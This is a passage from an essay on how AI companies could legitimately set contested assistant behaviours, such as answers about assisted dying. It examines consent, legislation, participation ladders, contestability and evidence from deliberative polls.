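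A public panel couldn't prove that the decision is right either. Its defenders would say that it offers a political justification instead, but that works only if people accept the panel's procedure and the company has to follow the panel's result.

### Harms that almost everyone condemns

The company can know that some answers are wrong, such as one that coaches a despairing 17-year-old to die, without settling the dispute over assisted dying. The case for specialists is strongest here. If a panel voted to remove the helpline number from the assistant's reply to the teenager, but suicide prevention specialists had good evidence that including it saved lives, the company should keep the number.

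When people with opposed moralities condemn the same harm for different reasons, they are less likely to be making the same mistake than people who all rely on the same doctrine. Even wide agreement doesn't prove a judgment right, though, since many moral traditions once tolerated slavery.

People who agree about harms can still disagree about how to trade them off. Almost everyone condemns helping a despairing teenager to die, and most people think it is wrong to refuse to answer a dying man. A stricter safety filter would prevent more of the first harm but cause more of the second. Suppose it stopped one dangerous answer for every 500 terminally ill adults it wrongly turned away. Specialists could estimate that ratio, but they aren't trained to judge whether it is acceptable.

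Steingrüber and Baum also worry that shared principles will be too thin to regulate an AI system, and they suggest combining expert judgement with public participation. For example, the public could identify the considerations that matter, and experts could add any that were missing or veto some. For the filter, patients and disabled people could describe how each kind of mistake would affect them, and specialists could estimate how often it would happen. Someone would still have to decide how many patients it is acceptable to refuse wrongly in order to stop one dangerous answer.

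## The view that being asked is not enough: consent, law and the power to object

If a mini-public recommended a filter that wrongly turns away 500 dying adults for every dangerous answer it stops, and specialists checked the figures, those adults would still have no power over the filter. Some critics think no amount of consultation makes up for this. They want the people who bear the consequences to consent to the filter, or their elected representatives to authorize it by law, or at least a way for those people to get the decision reversed.

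### From asking to agreeing

A surgeon who asks a patient's opinion and then operates against her wishes has wronged her despite consulting her. John Locke took a similar view of government in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), arguing that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can come under another person's political power without agreeing to it. Few people ever agree expressly, so Locke added tacit consent. He thought anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or even travels on its roads has agreed to obey its government while they are there.

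John Locke argued that people tacitly consent to a government by living in its territory. David Hume objected that a man carried aboard a ship asleep doesn't accept the captain's authority by staying, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea. A company makes a claim like Locke's when it treats continued use of its assistant as agreement to its rules, and Hume's objection is stronger when users have worse alternatives.

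The American philosopher A. John Simmons argues that silence can count as consent, but only under certain conditions. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), he imagines a chairman who moves a board meeting to another day, asks for objections and hears none. The board members have consented, because they knew what he was asking, had an easy way to object, and would have lost little by objecting. Citizens hardly ever face a choice like this, so Simmons concludes that existing states lack authority over most of the people they govern.

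An open comment period is more like the board meeting than like living in a country, because it has a question and a deadline. But most people an assistant affects will never hear about the comment period, and the company can go ahead even if those who do hear about it object.

Simmons also distinguishes the reasons for having an institution from the institution's right over a particular person. A hospital may be well run and good for its town, which is a reason to keep it open, but it has no right to operate on a competent adult who refuses. Consent theorists can use this distinction to answer instrumentalists such as Arneson: good results might justify building the assistant without giving its maker any authority over the people it affects.

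### Risks that nobody agreed to

Consent works fairly well in surgery because the patient bears most of the risk. Technologies often impose small risks on many people. If everyone had an absolute right not to face risks they hadn't agreed to, nobody could drive, because every driver slightly endangers pedestrians who never gave permission.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson suggests a weaker right. People have a claim not to have risks imposed on them, but the claim can give way if the risk is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Pedestrians put up with traffic partly because ambulances and delivery vans use the same roads. The disabled man who fears pressure to die is worse placed than the pedestrians if he never uses the assistant and gains little from other people's use of it. Under Hansson's test, the company would have to show that the arrangement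 is good for him, not just for users on average. Asking him would help the company find out, but the fairness of the arrangement, rather than his being asked, would justify the risk.

It also matters when the company counts the harm. Suppose a setting gives each of 50 million non-users a one-in-a-million chance of dying because relatives put pressure on them. The company should then expect about 50 deaths. Some philosophers judge the setting by the risk each person faces beforehand, which a small benefit to each could outweigh. Others judge it by what the 50 will lose, and a slightly more helpful assistant for everyone else seems a poor reason for their deaths. Consent fits the first approach better because people have to give it before they know who will be harmed, and someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk has not obviously accepted being one of the 50.

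### Why everyone would have a veto

If a decision needs the consent of everyone it affects, any one of them can stop it. When it affects many people, even very wide support is unlikely to be enough. If each person independently has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that 100 people all agree is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 1,000 people, it is about 0.004%.

Locke expected illness, business and differences of opinion to make unanimity next to impossible, so he required it only once, when people form a political community. After that, the majority decides. Neither the users of an assistant nor the non-users have ever formed such a community.

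Vetoes also give people who are happy with a setting a reason to refuse it until the company pays them. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock treated this as a trade-off. When a larger share of the group must agree to a decision, members are less likely to suffer from what the others choose, but bargaining takes more time and effort. They thought people would sensibly keep very demanding rules for decisions that could hurt them badly and accept weaker rules for the rest. That doesn't help much with assisted dying, where people on both sides think the wrong setting could hurt someone badly.

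A veto is most attractive when doing nothing is harmless. Here, refusing to give advice is itself one of the disputed settings, so a campaigner could veto it just as the archbishop could veto advice. If everyone could veto any setting, the company would have none left to use.

Letting each user opt out of a setting would avoid the vetoes, but the disabled man still couldn't opt out of what his relatives' assistants tell them. People who live near a hazardous site can't opt out individually either, which is why some governments have sought consent from whole communities.

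### Canada's nuclear waste repository

In 2007, after a three-year national dialogue, Canada decided to bury its used nuclear fuel deep underground in a place with willing and informed host communities, according to the Government of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository*. The Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which Canada's nuclear power companies fund, began looking for a site in 2010. An American Nuclear Society article, reposted in nuclear-news' *Canada* (2026), reports that two candidate sites remained by 2019. In 2024, the township of Ignace and Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, both in northwestern Ontario, agreed to host the repository.

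The organisation went beyond consulting these two communities and obtained their consent. The plan called for willing hosts, so a refusal should have led the organisation to look for another site. Wabigoon Lake also kept some power after agreeing, because it is running its own assessment and approval process alongside the federal one.

Ignace announced in May 2026 that it had been paid C$10 million under its hosting agreement, and members of Wabigoon Lake received payouts in 2025 from a payment to their government. Payment doesn't make consent worthless, since people reasonably accept risky jobs for higher wages, but it makes it harder to tell whether the hosts thought burying the waste was right or only that the terms were good. A community can also consent without every member agreeing, so if the repository goes ahead, residents of Ignace who opposed it will get it anyway.

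The neighbours did not have the same choice. The city of Dryden is about 20 kilometres from Wabigoon Lake and has no hosting agreement, although the waste organisation's own assessments found that it would experience significant social and economic effects. In October 2026 its council asked the federal government not to fast-track the project, but did not oppose the repository itself. The campaign group We the Nuclear Free North goes further, pointing out in Wawa-news' *Federal Initiative to Fast-Track Approvals for Deep Geological Repository* (2026) that the chiefs of Grand Council Treaty #3, whose territory includes the site, unanimously opposed the project weeks before the organisation chose the site.

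People along the transport routes have an interest too. The repository would take about six million fuel bundles, and many First Nations and municipalities in the region object to moving them by truck or rail, according to the Fort Frances Times' *Full vetting on waste plan urged*. The waste organisation replies that Canada has never had a transport accident involving nuclear waste. Even if the risk is very small, nobody asked those communities for the kind of agreement Ignace gave.

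In 2026 the federal government began two processes that are in tension with each other. In June, ministers proposed listing the repository as a project of national interest. World Nuclear News' *Canadian repository put forward for federal support* (2026) quotes the government's explanation that listing would shift the regulatory focus "from 'whether' the project should proceed to 'how' it will proceed". In July, an impact assessment started, and an independent review panel will examine the project, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Deep Geological Repository (DGR) for Canada's Used Nuclear Fuel Project* (2026).

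The government must consult Indigenous peoples before it lists a project, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada Initiates Process to List Major Projects under the Building Canada Act* (2026). In a letter quoted in Wawa-news' *WTNFN Expresses Support for Grand Council Treaty #3* (2026), Treaty #3 Grand Chief Francis Kavanaugh asked the Prime Minister to change course and begin meaningful consultation. The public originally had until 26 October to comment on the listing. The government has since extended the deadline to 15 January 2027, according to NetNewsLedger's *Federal review of Revell nuclear repository designation remains open for comment* (2026).

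Canada obtained consent from two communities and is consulting everyone else. It could have sought consent from more communities, but each would have had a veto, and it could not have asked the people who will live near the waste in a thousand years. Leaving the fuel at the reactor sites, where it is now in temporary storage, would not solve the problem either, because the people who live nearby didn't agree to keep it permanently. The hosts' agreement is a good reason to put a repository near Ignace rather than in a town that refused, but a much weaker reason to think that everyone else has to accept burial.

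An assistant has no site, so the nearest thing to a host community is probably a country, whose legislature could agree or refuse on its citizens' behalf.

### Authorisation by law

Another Canadian dispute was about whether the law required consent at all. Kebaowek First Nation challenged the nuclear regulator's approval of a separate facility for low-level waste at Chalk River. In 2021 Canada had passed an Act committing the government to bring federal law into line with the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which includes a standard of free, prior and informed consent. In 2025 a federal judge ruled that the regulator should have taken the declaration into account. The Federal Court of Appeal overturned that ruling on 16 October 2026. It held that the Act provides a framework for later changes to the law, and that making those changes is the government's job, not the regulator's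 (Torys' *Kebaowek*, 2026).

The regulator still had a duty to consult. JFK Law's *UNDRIP's Promise Deferred* (2026) criticises the gap the ruling leaves between what Canada has promised Indigenous peoples and what they can enforce. Someone who thinks only elected bodies may settle such questions for everyone could share that criticism and still accept the ruling, because Parliament can close the gap by passing a clearer law.

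The case for leaving these decisions to legislatures is strong. Citizens have an equal vote in electing the members, who debate in public and can lose their seats. A later parliament can repeal an earlier one's laws. By contrast, nobody elected the 100 members of a company's mini-public, and nobody can remove them if they do badly.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* draws a similar contrast between laws, which in democracies ideally come from open and accountable institutions, and the rules for AI systems, most of which private companies currently write. It attributes the advantages of law mainly to this public legitimacy. One of its proposals is to design AI systems to follow the laws that would apply to a person doing the same thing, whether or not those laws legally cover AI. In England and Wales, for example, encouraging suicide is a crime, so an assistant that followed this rule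 could not urge a frightened patient to die, even if a panel had approved it.

But the paper calls legal compliance a "lower bound", and the law leaves many of the company's choices open. For example, a ban on encouraging suicide doesn't settle whether an assistant should answer a factual question about assisted-dying clinics in Switzerland. If the legislature has never considered assistants, its silence is weak evidence that it meant to let companies choose.

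In *Public Constitutional AI* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri adapts the American and European practice of writing constitutions to AI. He starts from a method developed by the company Anthropic, which trains a model on a written list of principles called a constitution. Abiri thinks that writing the principles down makes them easier to inspect, but doesn't explain the model's individual answers or give the principles democratic authority. He proposes that ordinary citizens help write the constitution, and that "AI courts" decide disputed cases and build up case law for developers to use in training.

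Suppose citizens agreed that an assistant must respect both life and personal choice. An AI court could then rule on how it should answer the woman in Madrid who asks how to apply for euthanasia, and developers could train the model on that ruling. She, or a group acting for her, would be able to take a complaint to the court. But a constitution written by citizens is only advice unless something, most obviously a law, obliges the company to adopt it.

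Legislatures are slow, though. France's citizens' convention reported in 2023, and the law followed in 2026. An AI company may replace its model several times in three years, and its assistant has to respond to questions about dying in the meantime. Setting broad limits and leaving the details to experts, as Stone and Mittelstadt suggest, would be faster but would return the contested choices to unelected people.

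Legislatures are also national. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* lists several places whose law might apply, including the locations of the developer, the servers, the user and other affected people. For example, a woman in London might ask a Californian company's assistant how her mother in Paris could get help to die. The mother may have a legal right to that help even though it is banned where her daughter lives. Following the user's local law would ignore the law of the mother's country. Someone also has to choose which place's law applies, and the paper names legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. If developers choose, the company again decides whose law to follow.

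The argument from elections doesn't apply to people who live under governments they didn't elect. A company might still obey the law in such a country for other reasons, such as protecting its staff, but it couldn't claim that users there had authorised the setting through their representatives.

### Arnstein's ladder

Consent and legislation both concern who may make the decision. Other critics are more interested in whether people can fight it. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on American urban programmes, gave the best-known account of how participation can leave power where it was. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) sorts participation into eight rungs by how much power people actually get. The company's options might look like this:

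| Rung | What the company might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Recruit an advisory board to lend its name to the assistant |
| 2. Therapy | Hold sessions to calm objectors down |
| 3. Informing | Announce the setting it has chosen |
| 4. Consultation | Survey people or invite comments |
| 5. Placation | Let a panel make recommendations, then decide which are feasible |
| 6. Partnership | Change the setting only by agreement with the panel |
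| 7. Delegated power | Let the panel decide within agreed limits |
| 8. Citizen control | Hand the setting over to a body run by affected people |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation and the next three tokenism. Only the top three give people real power. A mini-public whose report the company is free to ignore therefore gets no higher than placation, however good the discussion was.

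She also explained that powerful people might prefer the middle rungs because consultation lets them claim to have considered every side while things stay as they were. The legal scholars Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, apply this warning to AI companies, which may leave contentious matters off the agenda to protect their commercial aims. The paper cites interviews in which AI practitioners described narrow, rapid consultations that seldom included the early stage of deciding what problem a product should solve.

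Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a consultation is a cover for a decision already made. A company that adopts its panel's advice may have wanted the same thing all along. The best evidence would be a statement, published before the consultation, of which findings would make the company change or drop the setting.

Arnstein partly admitted a weakness in her ladder. She treated citizens and powerholders as two blocs to show the contrast between them, but acknowledged that each contains many competing groups. When the affected people disagree, moving up the ladder gives some of them power over the rest. The disabled man, for example, would see citizen control of the assistant very differently if right-to-die campaigners ran the controlling body.

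### Who a consensus leaves out

A company could respond to Arnstein by promising to follow whatever its panel agreed, but other critics doubt that the agreement would be fair. In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the American political scientist Lynn Sanders pointed to studies of juries in which men talked more than women and jurors tended to pick high-status men as leaders. She argued that people give more credit to calm, general arguments than to anger or personal stories, and that some groups have more practice at speaking in the favoured way. A panel may therefore side with a retired lawyer over a bereaved son who shouts that the assistant killed his father, even if the son has the better argument.

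Sanders suggested giving more weight to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without having to turn it into a proposal everyone can share. This would help the bereaved son get a hearing, but the panel's members would still have to argue or vote at some point to choose between his testimony and that of a woman whose mother died in agony.

Iris Marion Young, whose account of domination Wielinga and Buijsman use, was a friendlier critic. *Activist Challenges to Deliberative Democracy* (2001) sets out an argument between a deliberative democrat and an activist who would rather protest than join the discussion. The activist complains that the powerful decide which options are discussed. She also thinks that people in an unequal society can sincerely agree because they share assumptions they learned from living in it. For instance, a panel might unanimously accept that a severely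 disabled life is a tragedy, and then write a compassionate answer that horrifies many disabled people. Young thought that democracy needs both discussion and protest, despite the tension between them.

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe went further, arguing that every consensus depends on some exclusion. On her view, an agreement is a temporary result of one side's power, and presenting it as what reasonable people think hides the fact that some people lost. She wanted politics to turn enemies into adversaries, who keep fighting over the result but accept each other's right to fight. Her theory would count against a company that announced "the public's view" on assisted dying, even if 95 of 100 panel members had signed it.

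Deliberative democrats have good replies to much of this. As Cohen and Suzor acknowledge, many now make room for stories and emotion and try to clarify disagreements instead of smoothing them over. A panel can publish a minority report or stop at meta-agreement. Habermas could also say that Sanders's jurors broke his rules, since on his theory an agreement is suspect if some people didn't have an equal chance to speak. Her evidence would then be a reason to run discussions better.

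Protest isn't an equal contest either. A well-funded church or campaign group can hire lawyers and organise a large demonstration, while a dying patient can do neither. Mouffe also requires adversaries to share some commitment to liberty and equality, so her own politics excludes people who reject these. If every political arrangement excludes someone, critics can't condemn a consensus just for excluding people. They have to show that it excluded the wrong people or gave them no later chance to take part.

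These replies work better for deliberation in general than for a consultation that a company runs about its own product. A moderator can give every participant equal time, but the company still chose the question and can disregard the panel's views once it ends.

### Making a company's decision contestable

Cohen and Suzor think that participation should come with a standing power to challenge what the company does. They draw on Robert Dahl, who treated competition from opponents as a mark of democracy, and on Pettit, who wanted citizens to be able to contest decisions through courts and ombudsmen. A realistic threat of challenge makes powerful people more responsive. The power to challenge also lets people the company never thought to consult object, which matters for a general-purpose AI system because its uses, and so the people it affects, keep changing.

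They set out three conditions, which could work as follows for the assistant:

- People need to be able to organise. One patient who gets a refusal can't tell whether it was a glitch, but a hospice charity that collects 300 refusals can show a pattern and has the staff to pursue it.
- The company must separate powers. The team that chose the setting shouldn't judge complaints about it.
- Challengers need information that the company doesn't control. Independent auditors could pose as users and check whether the assistant behaves as the company says.

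Some of this needs legislation, since a firm is unlikely to give its critics a power it can't take back. Cohen and Suzor don't think every decision should be open to challenge by everyone, or that all opposition should go through official channels. As an example of opposition outside those channels, they mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars.

People can have a right to challenge a system's answers without having any say in the question it was built to address. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes diversity in what a system produces from affected people's authority over how its makers define the problem. That authority depends on what Mushkani calls procedural standing. People have it if they can help shape the decisions made about a system, challenge them and seek to have them changed, but not if they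 only provide data.

One of his examples is a two-year project with 30 community organisations on AI-generated images of public spaces. Participants came up with 634 concepts of what makes a space good, and workshops reduced these to six criteria, such as safety and comfort. People then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, which the researchers turned into training data by majority vote. People chose the resulting model's images more often than the original model's, but they also often chose neither. Mushkani suggests that these neutral answers might reflect real disagreement, or a quality that an image can't show, and that training on a winner and a loser for each pair would hide this. His examples are illustrations from his own earlier projects, so they don't show how common the problem is.

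He accepts that AI developers have to simplify, but objects when they do it without recording the dissent or letting anyone reopen the categories. In the assistant example, the choice between refusing, informing and advising is already a simplification. A palliative care nurse might think the assistant's main job is to get a person on the phone, and what it says about the law hardly matters. If the company only lets her appeal against particular answers, she can win every appeal without her proposal ever being considered.

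Contestability can keep a dispute going when both sides use it. If the company switches from refusal to neutral information after a challenge from patients, the archbishop can challenge the new setting the next day. Somebody needs the authority to end the argument for a while, whether it comes from a law or from an agreement between the parties. Appeals also take time. A man with two months to live gains nothing from an appeal that takes six, so for him the important decision is which setting applies in the meantime.

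## Whether discussion brings agreement, and whether it lasts

A company would face fewer appeals over its assistant if the two sides of a dispute could reach a shared view through discussion. Habermas expected argument to bring people together on some questions, while Hampshire expected moral conflict to continue regardless of argument. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by asking people for their opinions before and after they discuss a dispute.

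### Two models of influence

Suppose half the members of a mini-public start at 2 on a ten-point scale of support for an assistant that discusses assisted dying, and the other half start at 8. In each round, everyone moves to the midpoint between the group's current average and their own starting view. The average is 5, so people who started at 2 move to 3.5, and people who started at 8 move to 6.5. The average is still 5, so nobody moves again, and the gap stays at half its original size however long the discussion continues. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed the general version of this model.

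In an older model by the statistician Morris DeGroot, people have no attachment to their starting views. If they give half the weight to the average and half to their current view, the people who started at 2 move to 3.5, then 4.25, then about 4.6, and both sides eventually reach 5. Whether discussion leads to consensus therefore depends on how much weight people keep giving to their starting view, which is presumably a lot for someone like a Catholic archbishop.

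Attachment also affects where a group ends up. Suppose the people at 2 give a fifth of the weight to the average, while the people at 8 give it four-fifths. The two sides then settle at about 2.2 and 4.2, and the group's average falls from 5 to 3.2. The stubborn side hardly moves, and it pulls the others towards it without needing a better argument. Nobody in either model learns anything, unlike Aumann's two doctors, who changed their estimates because each could infer the other's test result. So a company whose panel converges can't assume that better arguments were the cause.

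### Convergence with and without discussion

*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared participants in two large deliberative polls with control groups. Both polls ran on Stanford's online platform, in collaboration with Meta, Facebook's parent company. In 2022, 6,342 people from 32 countries discussed bullying and harassment in the metaverse's shared virtual worlds. In 2023, 1,529 people from four countries discussed generative AI. Participants read balanced briefings, met in small groups up to four times and put questions to experts, while an automated moderator limited each speaker to 45 seconds at a time. The control groups, of 6,101 and 1,094 people, answered the same questions twice without briefings or discussion. Everyone rated proposals from 0 to 10.

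The researchers measured disagreement by the variance, which is roughly the average squared distance between each person's score and the mean. In the control groups, it fell on almost every question, rising on only 2 of 71 in 2022 and 1 of 44 in 2023. Taking a survey a second time apparently brings people's answers a little closer together. A company that surveyed its panel before and after a discussion, with no control group, could easily credit the discussion with agreement that repeating the survey would have produced anyway.

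Discussion had less predictable effects. Among the people who talked, disagreement grew on 28 of the 71 questions in 2022 and on 4 of the 44 in 2023. On the median question in 2022, the variance fell by 4.0% among people who discussed the metaverse and by 6.8% among controls, who didn't. In 2023 it fell more among discussants (9.3%) than among controls (5.8%). Goyal and colleagues suggest that the issue, the arguments and people's starting opinions all matter, but they can't separate these factors with their data.

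The variance also doesn't show who moved. Suppose four people score 2, 4, 6 and 8. If their scores become 4, 5, 6 and 7, they have moved closer together and stayed in the same order. If the scores become 6, 4, 7 and 5 instead, the spread is the same, but the person who began at the bottom now scores higher than the person who began at the top. Kendall's rank correlation measures this difference. It is the share of pairs of people that kept their order minus the share that switched. In the first case all six pairs keep their order, so the correlation is 1. In the second, three pairs keep their order and three switch, so the correlation is 0.

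In the averaging models, people who all use the same weights never change order, so reshuffling suggests that something besides averaging is happening. Goyal and colleagues found more reshuffling among discussants on 69 of the 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of the 44 in 2023. They interpret this as a sign that people reconsidered their positions and didn't just drift towards the middle.

The effect is consistent but small. In 2022 the median correlation was 0.248 among discussants and 0.296 among controls, who had never discussed the subject. That means roughly 38 of every 100 pairs of discussants switched order, compared with 35 of every 100 pairs of controls. Most of the switching must therefore have another cause, most likely that people don't give very stable answers to questions about the metaverse. Careless answers can reorder a group as much as careful thought can, so the correlation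 alone isn't enough to show that anyone was persuaded. The figures also leave out people who had no opinion in either survey, though helping such people form one may be among the more useful effects of discussion.

Goyal and colleagues studied what changes people's opinions, using a 2021 event in which 617 people from American colleges and universities discussed political, climate and economic reforms. They used a language model to score 6,232 statements for support of the proposal, novelty, and use of examples or anecdotes. Groups moved towards the side that speakers had supported. A one-point difference in average support, on a scale from 0 to 2, was associated with a shift in opinion of about 1.6 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Among people who had said nothing on that proposal, the shift was about 1.2 points. The association was stronger where speakers gave examples, but new arguments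 made no detectable difference.

This pattern fits the idea that people respond to reasons, but much of it would also appear if people just went along with the group. There was no control group, and the briefings may have changed people's minds before anyone spoke. The scoring also counts a vivid story as a justification. The bereaved son who blames the assistant for his father's death would therefore score well. Lynn Sanders might welcome that, but his score wouldn't show whether the company should change anything.

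### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of America in One Room, a deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. Over a long weekend, 526 registered American voters discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They stayed in the same groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained not to reveal any views, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 voters did not attend but answered the same poll questions.

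The researchers concentrated on the 26 of the 47 proposals where the parties were furthest apart. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and at least 15% of Republicans had chosen opposite ends of the scale, and most other members of each party leaned toward their own party's end. After the weekend, the parties were closer on 22 of the 26. The researchers judged the change significant on 20, compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed.

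Some of the shifts were large. The share of Republicans who wanted the country to take fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Democrats' support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn fell from 62% to 21%.

The gap between the parties could shrink even when both moved in the same direction. Democrats and Republicans both became more opposed to taking fewer refugees, but Republicans moved further, which left the parties 2.3 points apart, down from 3.75. On a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, the gap grew slightly.

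People also felt warmer toward the other party. Beforehand, Democrats and Republicans each rated the other side at about 20 out of 100 for warmth. Afterwards, the ratings were 33 and 35. Among people with the most extreme opinions, the rating rose by 24 points for Republicans and 16 for Democrats. Hampshire would probably have valued this more than the changes in policy views, because opponents who dislike each other less may find it easier to accept a defeat. An archbishop and a right-to-die campaigner could also come to dislike each other less after a weekend together, even if neither changed his mind.

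Fishkin and colleagues expected partisans to change their views because many had formed their opinions after hearing only one side. If they are right, discussion should have the least effect on people who already know their opponents' best arguments. Most members of a randomly selected panel haven't spent years answering their opponents, as the archbishop and the campaigner have, so they may be more like the voters in Dallas.

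### What lasted and what didn't

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) followed both groups over the next year. They combined each person's answers on the 26 proposals into one score, from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The participants' scores changed considerably over the weekend, but by July 2020, ten months later, they had moved most of the way back. The researchers concluded that the long-term effects "appear to wash out" when compared with the control group.

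The effect on political engagement lasted longer. In 2020, participants were more likely than controls to follow the presidential campaign closely and to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although the weekend hadn't covered this. The researchers call the change a civic awakening.

Participants also planned to vote differently. Shortly before the election, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. The researchers found no sign that survey dropout explained the difference. But they attribute only about a 2% increase in the probability of voting for Biden to the weekend's shift in policy views, so much of the difference remains unexplained. People who had returned to roughly their old policy opinions were apparently voting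 differently, and it would be rash to treat this as evidence that the arguments they heard in Dallas still influenced them.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that fading opinions aren't a problem for a consultation, because its purpose is to find out what people think when the issues are fresh and they have engaged with both sides. That judgement can serve as a recommendation even if they later forget how they reached it, just as a jury's verdict still stands if a juror has doubts a year later.

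This is a good reply if the company only wants advice. It works less well if the company says that people who first opposed its setting came to accept it, because that claim about what they think may be false within a year. The opinions from Dallas didn't last through an election campaign, so they fell short of the agreement Rawls wanted, which would survive a change in who held power.

The later opinions weren't obviously worse. The participants went home to bitter campaigning and one-sided news, which may have outweighed what they had learned. But they also had ten months to think of replies to arguments that they hadn't been able to answer during the discussion. A company could handle this uncertainty by asking its panel again after six months, along with a control group, and reopening for review any setting that had lost support.

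### Discussion that drives people apart

Cass Sunstein, who recommended agreeing on cases instead of theories, also described what he called the law of group polarisation, which holds that like-minded people who discuss an issue tend to end up more extreme than they began. He gave two main explanations. Suppose five opponents of assisted dying discuss it together. First, each knows a few arguments against it that the others haven't heard, and hardly anyone mentions an argument in favour, so they all leave with more reasons for the view they already held. Second, they compare themselves with each other, and someone who thought of himself as a firm opponent may harden his position when he finds that he is the mildest person there.

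Simple averaging can't fully account for this. If people only average their opinions, nobody can end up beyond the most extreme starting view, so a group that starts between 6 and 8 can't finish at 9. New arguments and the wish to keep up with the others can move it that far.

A deliberative poll tries to remove both causes. Random assignment mixes the groups, the briefings cover both sides, and participants give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire. Citizens' juries and many other mini-publics instead ask members for a joint recommendation, which puts more pressure on dissenters.

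In *Deliberation and polarization* (2023), Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues reviewed 80 studies published between 1966 and 2022, from short classroom discussions to citizens' assemblies that met over several weekends. Discussion generally reduced polarisation when researchers organised it as deliberative democrats recommend, and more often increased it when they didn't. The effect seemed to depend on the mix of people in the group, whether it had a facilitator, and whether it met in person or online.

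But the review can't establish how discussion has this effect, because few of the studies tested competing explanations. Many researchers also assumed that a well-designed event would produce good discussion, without measuring whether it did. Caluwaerts and colleagues warn that journals may favour studies with positive results. Most of the studies on prominent issues dealt with immigration or climate change. New facts can do more to change people's minds on those issues than on whether it is wrong to help someone die.

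One suggestion for protecting minorities is to consult disabled people separately, so that a panel's majority can't outvote them. Separate meetings would give them room to develop their own case, but could also produce the hardening that Sunstein describes. The political theorist John Dryzek and colleagues argue that even like-minded groups become less extreme under good deliberative conditions. If so, the company should give the separate meetings the same balanced briefings and trained moderators as the main panel. If participants still became more strongly opposed, the company couldn't dismiss their view as group polarisation, because they might have discovered that others shared an experience each had thought was theirs alone.

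### Assisted dying in the French convention

The French citizens' convention of 2022–23 discussed assisted dying, the same moral question the company's assistant has to handle. Its members met for 27 days, far longer than the voters in Dallas. At the end, about three-quarters of them favoured allowing some form of assisted dying and about a quarter remained opposed. The majority was divided over whether patients should have to take the drug themselves or could ask a doctor to give it to them.

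Nearly a month of discussion left a large minority unconvinced. The final vote alone also doesn't show how much of the majority resulted from the discussion. French opinion polls had for years found wide support for changing the law, so random selection would have brought in many supporters from the start.

More than nine in ten members nevertheless approved the final report, which gave both the majority's and the minority's reasons. At least some opponents of assisted dying must have voted for it, presumably because they thought it described the dispute fairly. A statement written so that everyone would sign it, whether members or an AI system drafted it, could have hidden the fact that a quarter of members disagreed.

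The convention's result also didn't spread to people who hadn't taken part. When the National Assembly created the right to assisted dying in July 2026, 55% of the deputies who voted for or against it were in favour, a much narrower majority than the convention's. The law settled what doctors and patients in France may do, but left people's moral disagreement largely unchanged. Likewise, even if all 100 members of a company's panel came to agree, hundreds of millions of users would not have heard the arguments that convinced them.

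### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Meta-agreement requires only that people agree on what the options are and how they differ. They can still prefer different ones. This can be enough to prevent the kind of majority cycle that worried Gabriel. In the earlier example, 99 people are split equally between refusers (who rank the settings refuse, inform, advise), informers (inform, advise, refuse) and advisers (advise, refuse, inform). Whichever setting the company picks, there is another that two-thirds of them prefer.

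Now suppose the groups talk, and the advisers come to see the settings as points on a line, ordered by how far the assistant goes into the subject. Informing is closer to advising than refusing is, so they now rank advise first, inform second and refuse third. Inform then beats refuse with the votes of the informers and advisers, and beats advise with the votes of the informers and refusers. This removes the cycle, although each setting is still the first choice of exactly 33 people.

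The economist Duncan Black proved the general result in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if everyone can place the options on the same line and likes each option less the further it is from their own favourite. With an odd number of voters, the favourite of the person in the middle then beats every other option. The company would have a clear winner, and nobody could change the result by changing the order of the votes.

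In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion has this effect, using nine deliberative polls covering thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the British monarchy and Australia's choice of head of state. For each issue, they looked for the line that fitted the largest number of people's rankings and calculated the share of people it fitted. In the example above, that share is 66 out of 99 before the advisers change their ranking and 99 out of 99 afterwards.

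On average, the share rose by about 10 percentage points. The largest increase came in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants considered whether neighbouring towns should share their property-tax revenue. The options ran naturally from full local control to compulsory sharing, and the share of people whose rankings fitted that line rose from 52% to 80%. As an experiment, half the New Haven participants discussed tax first and the other half began with the local airport. In both halves, the increase on tax came largely or entirely while people were discussing tax, so the discussion itself was probably responsible.

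Agreement on the answer mostly fell. List and colleagues measured it by how concentrated people's first choices were, and it rose on only four of the thirteen issues. In one of the Texas polls, the share of people naming a first choice for electricity supply who picked the most popular initial option fell from 72% before discussion to 35% afterwards. Their disagreement was clearer, though, because more of their rankings fitted a single ordering of the options along a line.

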